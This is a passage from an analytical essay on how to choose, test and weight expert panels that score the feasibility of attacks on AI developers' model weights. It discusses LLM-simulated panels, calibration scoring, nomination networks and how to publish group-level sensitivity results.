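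Discussion can also make a simulated panel worse. When most of the simulated experts misread the question about ransom payments, one Opus 4.1 role read it correctly and answered $575,000. The summary then described one expert's estimate as notably higher than the rest. In the next round the role lowered its answer to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. Human experts can also give in to a majority, but here the panel came closer to agreement by losing its only correct answer. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, because the final spread is too narrow.

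### Why a written role returns a stereotype

If a prompt describes a defender as conservative and the model gives low estimates, the model is following the prompt, and the result isn't evidence that real defenders would give low estimates. Real defenders have reasons to err in both directions. A prompt writer who thought defenders were alarmist could describe them that way and would probably get higher estimates. A comparison of simulated professions therefore partly measures what the prompt writer already believed about them.

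Deleting the line about bias wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would still rely on what it had learned about the profession, mostly from public text. Telling it to answer as a former intelligence analyst doesn't give it the secret files that analyst would have read. Nor does telling it to answer as an offensive operator give it the details of that operator's failed break-ins, which are seldom published. Adding the missing professions to SaferAI's five roles would make the list look more complete without giving the model this knowledge.

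When simulating experts, GPT-5.1 mentioned its role or background in about 19 percent of its written reasons and Opus 4.1 in 10 percent, while the human experts never mentioned theirs. A reader could easily take such remarks as a sign of professional experience, but the estimates barely depended on the role.

Simulated experts are therefore a poor replacement for people who refuse. Suppose the organizers fill SaferAI's 34 empty places with simulated experts whose answers resemble those of the nine participants. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the apparent standard error of the mean falls from 0.33 to 0.15 because the panel has 43 answers. But if the people who refused would have scored half a point lower than the participants, the average is still 0.4 points too high.

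Language models can do more useful work before the human experts begin. As the ransom question showed, a simulated panel can reveal ambiguous wording, which organizers can fix before the experts spend time on it. Organizers can also put the same questions to several models and compare the answers. They have good reason to ask more human experts where the models disagree, but agreement doesn't justify asking fewer, since all the models may lack the same secret evidence.

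Such checks are practical because they are fast and cheap. Repeating the ransomware exercise took Lorenz and Fritz about 11 minutes per model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Opus 4.1. They could also update an assessment when new evidence appeared. In a similar exercise on rising sea levels, adding measurements made after 2018 lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11 to 28 percent.

Human experts shouldn't see the simulated estimates before giving their own. Murray and colleagues worry that experts who review a finished set of figures may anchor on them, and a simulated panel's answers could have the same effect. When the experts discuss their first-round answers, organizers can show them the model's arguments without its numbers.

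## How to choose the experts and report their scores

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for choosing a panel on attacks against AI developers. Researchers have tested parts of one, mostly in other fields, and the rest has to come from reasoning and arithmetic. Organizers could take seven steps, in this order:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. List what a judge of each kind of attack must have seen | Reasoning only |
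| 2. Set the number of seats per group before inviting anyone | Reasoning and arithmetic |
| 3. Collect nominations from several unconnected networks | Reasoning only |
| 4. Screen individuals | Tested in the life sciences and in cybersecurity surveys, but not on secret state attacks |
| 5. Record interests and decide who votes | Used in earthquake studies, untested on security panels |
| 6. Give everyone a common core of questions, and specialists their own | Discussion between two rounds of private answers is tested; dividing the questions is reasoning |
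| 7. Publish the counts, and scores by group where anonymity allows | Reasoning and arithmetic |

### What a judge needs to have seen

Organizers should start from the attacks rather than from a list of well-known people. For each category of attack, they can write down what experience someone would need to rate it accurately, then which professions are likely to provide that experience. RAND used nine categories in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept all nine in 2026 but changed the attack vectors within them. The last two columns below are a first attempt to list the experience and professions for each category, not the result of a survey.

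| Category | Vectors, 2024 / 2026 | What a judge should have seen | Who has probably seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 / 3 | Exploits that failed as well as ones that worked | Offensive operators, defenders |
| Compromising credentials | 4 / 3 | Stolen logins, and how many employees fall for or report a deceptive message | Defenders, hired testers |
| Undermining access control | 4 / 2 | Flaws in login and encryption products | Offensive operators, vendors' engineers |
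| Bypassing access control | 3 / 2 | Forgotten copies and wrong settings inside real companies | Defenders, AI company security staff |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 / 5 | Attempts against the software that trains and runs models | AI company security staff, testers they hire |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 / 9 | Measured emissions, or operations that used wiretaps and microphones | Technical intelligence officers, hardware engineers |
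| Physical access | 7 / 9 | Entries that people abandoned, and what happened to those who were caught | Testers and officers who have entered buildings, hardware engineers |
| Supply chains | 3 / 4 | Tampered code or parts that someone traced to the source | Defenders for code, hardware engineers and intelligence officers for parts |
| Human intelligence | 5 / 7 | Approaches that employees refused or reported, as well as ones they accepted | Officers who have recruited agents, insider-threat specialists |

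Hardware engineers appear three times, although they aren't one of the usual professional groups, so an organizer who started from "offense, defense and intelligence" might not think to invite one.

A panel suited to judging attacks on model weights may not be suited to judging attacks on algorithmic insights. Human intelligence, physical access and nontrivial access account for 15 of the 38 attack vectors that target weights (39 percent) but 25 of the 44 that target insights (57 percent). These counts show how many questions would lack an informed judge if nobody on the panel knew the subject, though they don't measure how important each category is.

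Someone with a relevant job title has probably seen the right evidence, but organizers still have to ask. One useful question is whether the candidate has seen attempts of this kind fail. Someone who has seen only successes can still join if another panelist has seen the failures.

### Seats before names

Setting the number of seats for each profession before inviting anyone keeps the professions that are easiest to recruit from filling the panel. It also prevents someone from seeing the early scores and adding experts until the scores look right.

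One workable rule is that every attack vector needs at least three judges who have seen the relevant evidence, from at least two professions. One person can judge many vectors, so a panel of 12 may be enough for most of the list. If a seat stays empty, the organizers should report it as empty instead of giving it to another profession. In SaferAI's study, nine of 43 invited experts accepted. At that rate, filling 12 seats would take about 57 invitations, and each seat for a former intelligence officer may well take more invitations than the others.

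Nominations should come from networks that don't overlap much. If they all start with the security chiefs of AI companies, most of the candidates will be people those chiefs already know and trust. Organizers could also seek nominations from an association of former intelligence officers, a group of incident responders, a hardware laboratory and corporate fraud investigators, and record who nominated whom. *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) uses age, gender, experience, affiliation and world view as rough stand-ins for diversity of opinion. A security panel could also use the source of each nomination as a stand-in.

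The overlap between two lists of experts gives a rough estimate of how many qualified people both lists missed. Biologists use the same calculation to count wild animals. If one network names 30 qualified people, another names 20, and 10 people are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60. The lists contain 40 different names, so about 20 people are missing. The estimate is too low if people in the two networks know each other, and it leaves out anyone whom neither network would ever name.

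### Why a résumé is a poor screen

Organizers with more candidates than seats may favor the most senior. Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether this works in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011). They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 experts in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. Participants introduced themselves, then privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they and the others would do on test questions. Each participant then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, and the researchers already knew the answers.

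The experts' ratings of themselves and their colleagues were a poor guide to who did well. After discussion, the correlation between an expert's standing and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12, where a negative number means that better-regarded experts were more accurate. None of these correlations was statistically significant. The experts did largely agree about who would do well, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.94 between their ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them, even in workshops where most people had only just met.

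Status may still help a little. The six correlations average about −0.2, a link too weak to detect in workshops of 13 to 25 people. But such a weak link is of little use for choosing between two candidates, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them. Burgman later said much the same about an experiment with the US intelligence service. According to Pursuit's *When experts get it spectacularly wrong*, five groups worked independently, and all found that experience, publications and status were no guide to how well a person could judge an unknown fact.

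Results from cybersecurity are similar. For *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2018) gave 73 people 90 minutes to rate 30 software flaws on a standard severity scale, then compared their ratings with the official ones. Training or experience in security helped, but the 19 professionals, who typically had six years in the field, had no clear advantage over 19 students who had specialized in security. A person's particular mix of skills mattered more than their years of experience. Since the rating system was new to everyone, the professionals may have had less chance to use what they knew.

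The largest study of how to spot good judges in cybersecurity is *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014), by Holm, Sommestad and colleagues. It compares three possible signs of good calibration, using four surveys with 271 participants in total. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise correlated significantly with calibration. People who thought they knew more than others tended to be more experienced, so choosing by either sign would often produce the same candidates, but not necessarily the accurate ones. After the Baltic exercise, Holm and colleagues had expected weighting answers by expertise to help. The later surveys suggest that organizers shouldn't measure that expertise by years of experience or self-ratings.

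A résumé is still useful for the first step, because it can show whether someone has ever seen the kind of attack in question.

### Agreement and the lone specialist

Agreement with the other participants was the sign that did predict calibration in the four surveys. Its correlation with calibration averaged 0.407, so it accounts for roughly a sixth of the variation (0.407² = 0.17). An organizer could therefore drop the people who disagree most with everyone else, which would probably improve the panel a little on familiar questions.

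On secret attacks, screening experts for agreement could remove the most accurate ones. Suppose 11 panelists rate side-channel attacks 1, and a former intelligence officer who knows of several that worked rates them 4. The screen would remove the officer, the only person on the panel who had seen the evidence. Agreement is a sign of accuracy when most people are roughly right, because the accurate answers then cluster together, but when most people are wrong for the same reason, the accurate person is the outlier. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) notes that majority voting often fails when a few experts are outnumbered by many non-experts.

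*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly say yes. A method by Prelec and colleagues can still find the right answer by also asking people to predict how others will vote, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong, so they predict a lot of yes votes. The average prediction for no votes is therefore lower than their actual share, and the method chooses no.

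A security panel could try the same thing. Suppose four of 12 experts (33 percent) vote that an attack is feasible, but the panel predicted, on average, that only 15 percent would. "Feasible" is then surprisingly popular, which suggests that some people know something the others don't. The mathematical guarantee only holds for very large crowds, so with 12 people the result should be a reason to ask the four what they have seen, but shouldn't decide the score.

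### Test questions and performance weights

The best-known way of testing experts is Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model. The organizers include questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn. For each of these questions, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low estimate that the true value should fall below only 5 percent of the time, and a high estimate that it should exceed only 5 percent of the time. If the expert judges uncertainty well, over many questions 5 percent of the true values will fall below the low estimate, 45 percent between the low and middle estimates, 45 percent between the middle and high estimates, and 5 percent above the high estimate.

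The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss those proportions by at least as much as this one did:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2M × Σ s ln(s ÷ p))

where M is the number of test questions, p stands for the four expected shares, s for the shares that the expert achieved, and χ² for a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, an expert whose true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 into the four ranges scores 0.83, the highest possible. One whose true values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002, because six of the ten lie outside a range that should have held nine. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since otherwise an expert could do well by answering "between zero and a billion" every time. The two scores together determine how much weight the expert gets.

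*Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012) applied the method to 24 scenarios in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine. The weighted estimates of the success rate ranged from 15 to 67 percent for attacks on servers and from 43 to 67 percent for attacks on users' machines. Organizers can also use performance weights to combine experts' estimates of how often an attack occurs, how vulnerable the target is and how much damage follows, then use the results for each step of an attack path to calculate the overall risk.

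Good test questions are hard to find for a panel on AI developers. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) prefer predictions from the same subject whose answers will come out shortly after the panel meets, such as figures in a forthcoming official report. Past results from the same subject, or predictions from a neighboring one, are next best. For ordinary hacking, organizers could ask how many machines the attackers will take over in an upcoming exercise. They could also ask how many of the 1,223 exploit attempts in Holm and Sommestad's test network succeeded, if the panelists haven't read the answer (eight).

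Those tests are about weak attackers. Top state operations provide almost no questions with known answers, and the few operations that have become public are unrepresentative because they were discovered. An expert who predicts the results of an exercise well may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a state can bribe an engineer. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one type of task carries over to another, and suggest separate panels for separate sub-disciplines if resources allow. At the least, an insider-threat specialist's judgments about bribery shouldn't get less weight because the specialist failed a test about servers.

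RAND's five-point scale is also hard to test directly. Hanea and Nane cite a rule of thumb that each probability band needs enough test questions that at least four of the events are expected to happen and at least four are not. For bands centered on 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, that takes 40, 14, 8, 14 and 40 questions, or 116 in total. Testing experts with questions about quantities takes far fewer. The usual advice was eight to ten, but Hanea and Nane now argue for at least 15 when the panel has up to 35 questions of interest and a day or more to answer them.

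Organizers should be careful about using the results to exclude people. Of 322 experts in past applications of the method, 73 percent had a calibration score below 0.05, a common pass mark. If a panel of 12 did equally badly, about three people would be left, possibly all from one profession. Weighting experts equally also often works as well as weighting them by performance when the goal is a single best estimate, such as a feasibility score. Performance weights are better at describing how uncertain the estimate is.

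It therefore seems best to test the experts, both to train them and to check the scores. The experts would see their results before rating any attacks, and the organizers would publish a performance-weighted score next to the unweighted one so that readers know if the two lead to different requirements. Perhaps few people would object to being tested, since only one of 124 participants in Burgman's workshops refused to share their estimates, but former intelligence officers could be more reluctant than ecologists.

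### Who answers which questions

Each expert should declare their interests before seeing a worksheet, so the organizers can apply the conflict rules described earlier to each attack vector. Anyone who helps write the test questions can't sit on the panel.

Rating 38 vectors for five classes of attacker requires 190 scores, and rating 44 requires 220. Few people will do that carefully, and nobody knows enough to do all of it well. Organizers could give every expert the same core of about eight vectors, chosen from different categories, plus about ten from the expert's own specialty. Each expert would then give about 90 scores.

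The common core lets organizers compare scores across professions. If only intelligence officers rate wiretaps and only defenders rate stolen passwords, a high average from the officers could mean that officers tend to give high scores or that wiretaps work well. When both groups rate the same eight vectors, organizers can see which group tends to score higher.

All the experts also have to answer the same question. Cains, Flora and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Cyber Security and Cyber Security Risk within a Multidisciplinary Context*, asked researchers from several disciplines, in universities, government and the military, to define cyber security risk. The most prominent themes included the impact of a weakness, the probability of an outcome, and the context. An expert who thinks mainly of impact could give a high score to a devastating attack that rarely works. The worksheet should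 therefore repeat, above the scores, who is attacking, what the victim looks like, what counts as success, and that each score covers one operation.

Experts should be able to skip an attack vector. When they do score one, they should state how confident they are and whether their judgment comes from seeing such attacks, reading about them or reasoning. *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security* found that less certain raters tended to rate the severity of threats lower. If the same is true of feasibility, forcing unsure experts to answer could lower a score below the threshold for countermeasures. The organizers should assign the vectors and record each refusal to prevent experts from skipping only the sensitive questions.

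The best-supported part of this step is having experts answer privately, discuss their reasons, then answer privately again. In the IDEA protocol, which Hanea and Nane describe, the group sees the first answers without names, and the facilitator doesn't push for agreement. In all six of Burgman's workshops, which followed a similar order, the experts' average accuracy improved after the discussion. In five of the six, the group's final average was about as good as, or better than, the answers of its best-regarded member.

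### What to publish

For each profession, the organizers should report how many people they invited, how many accepted and how many seats stayed empty. For each attack vector, they should report how many people from each profession answered, how many skipped it, and how far apart the answers were. Readers can't infer anyone's opinion from these numbers unless a group is very small or unanimous.

The organizers should also recalculate every score with each profession left out in turn. If the requirement stays the same each time, distrust of vendors or spies is no reason to reject it. If leaving out a profession changes the requirement, readers will know that it depends on that profession's judgment.

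### Twelve seats and three attack vectors

In an invented example, a panel has 12 voting members and hears evidence from vendors, who don't vote. It rates three attack vectors for a standard state operation (OC4). It has already given all three a 1 for weaker attackers, so a mean of 1.5 or more, which rounds to at least 2, adds countermeasures at SL4.

| Group | Seats | Planting a job applicant | Side-channel attacks | Breaking tamper-resistant hardware |
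|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive operators | 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Defenders | 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Intelligence officers | 2 | 4, 4 | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Insider-threat specialists | 2 | 4, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| AI company staff | 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The organizers then calculate each mean in seven ways. Bold marks the results that would remove the requirement.

| Calculation | Planting a job applicant | Side-channel attacks | Breaking tamper-resistant hardware |
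|---|---|---|---|
| Every person counts equally | 2.83 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Every group counts equally | 2.90 | 1.63 | **1.47** |
| Without offensive operators | 2.89 | 1.56 | **1.33** |
| Without defenders | 3.00 | 1.78 | **1.44** |
| Without intelligence officers | 2.60 | **1.20** | 1.70 |
| Without insider-threat specialists | 2.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Without AI company staff | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

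The groups' averages differ by as much as two points, but the requirement for the planted applicant is the same whichever group scores it. The choice of experts hardly matters here, so the organizers don't need to examine it further.

The other two vectors have the same mean, 1.58, and would both appear as a 2 in a published table, but their scores depend on different people. The side-channel requirement exists only because of the two intelligence officers. Removing either officer would remove the requirement, since the mean falls to 1.36 without the one who said 4 and to 1.45 without the one who said 3. The officers may be right, because they may be the only two who have seen such attacks work. It would help if the organizers looked for a third officer from a different service and a hardware engineer who has measured emissions.

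The result for the tamper-resistant hardware depends on how much weight the organizers give people who know little about it. Suppose both intelligence officers spent their careers recruiting agents, and they and the insider-threat specialists gave a 1 because they had never heard of such an attack. If those four had skipped the question, the mean would have been 1.88, or 1.78 if each remaining group had equal weight. The requirement would then have stayed in under both ways of counting.

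### Small groups, several careers and cost

Publishing the second table could reveal the officers' answers. A reader who knows the panel's size can multiply the average score for side-channel attacks, 1.58, by 12 to get a total of 19. Without the two officers, the average is 1.20 across ten people, for a total of 12. The officers' scores therefore add up to 7, and each officer can subtract their own score to learn the other's.

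The organizers could publish only whether each requirement changes and withhold the mean scores. They could also merge small groups. Combining the intelligence officers with the insider-threat specialists makes a group of four with a mean of 2.25 for side-channel attacks, and leaving out all four still removes the requirement (the panel's mean falls to 1.25). But merging hides that the two professions disagreed completely. The organizers should choose a rule before they see the scores, so that they can't merge groups to hide an awkward result. For a very sensitive panel, a trusted outsider could hold the individual answers and run the calculations.

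Many experts belong to more than one group. Before the voting starts, the organizers should assign each person a main group, based on where that person gained most of their relevant experience, and record their other careers too. They can then check whether a different assignment would change the results. Suppose one of the three offensive operators, who gave side-channel attacks a 2, had also worked for an intelligence service. Moving that person to the intelligence group leaves the plain mean at 1.58 but lowers the mean with equal group weights from 1.63 to exactly 1.5, just enough to keep the requirement. If a requirement depends on how one person is classified, the organizers should mention this in the report.

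Organizers' budgets limit how much of this they can do. Twelve experts who each work for two days at $300 an hour cost $57,600, which is several times what SaferAI spent on one scenario and excludes the organizers' own time. Fifteen test questions at five minutes each would add $4,500. The cheapest steps are listing the necessary evidence, setting the seats, counting refusals and leaving out each group in turn. Together they take a few days and require only a spreadsheet, so organizers with little money should do them first. They could also start with a quick round of ratings and save the discussion and extra recruitment for vectors that score close to 1.5.

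### When the scores expire

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their assessments to need revisiting as capabilities advance. Reports should therefore state when the experts gave each score, which can be long before publication. The workshop for the 2026 study took place 14 months before the report came out.

The organizers should date each score and name the events that would reopen it, because a date alone doesn't make anyone update the score. One such event is a documented success by a class of attacker that the panel had rated 1. Another is the arrival of a widely available tool or AI model that performs a step which used to need a specialist. Scores should also expire, because successful state operations may stay secret for years and never prompt a review. A year seems reasonable for most vectors, and six months for those that involve AI models, though no study supports either number.

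When a score comes up for renewal, some of the original experts should rate the vector again alongside new ones. Suppose a panel's mean for a vector rises from 1.4 to 1.9 in a year, which adds a requirement. If the six people who sat on both panels moved only from 1.3 to 1.5, while the six new members average 2.3, most of the rise comes from the change of experts. Without the returning members, the organizers couldn't tell this, and a developer could spend millions to meet the new requirement.
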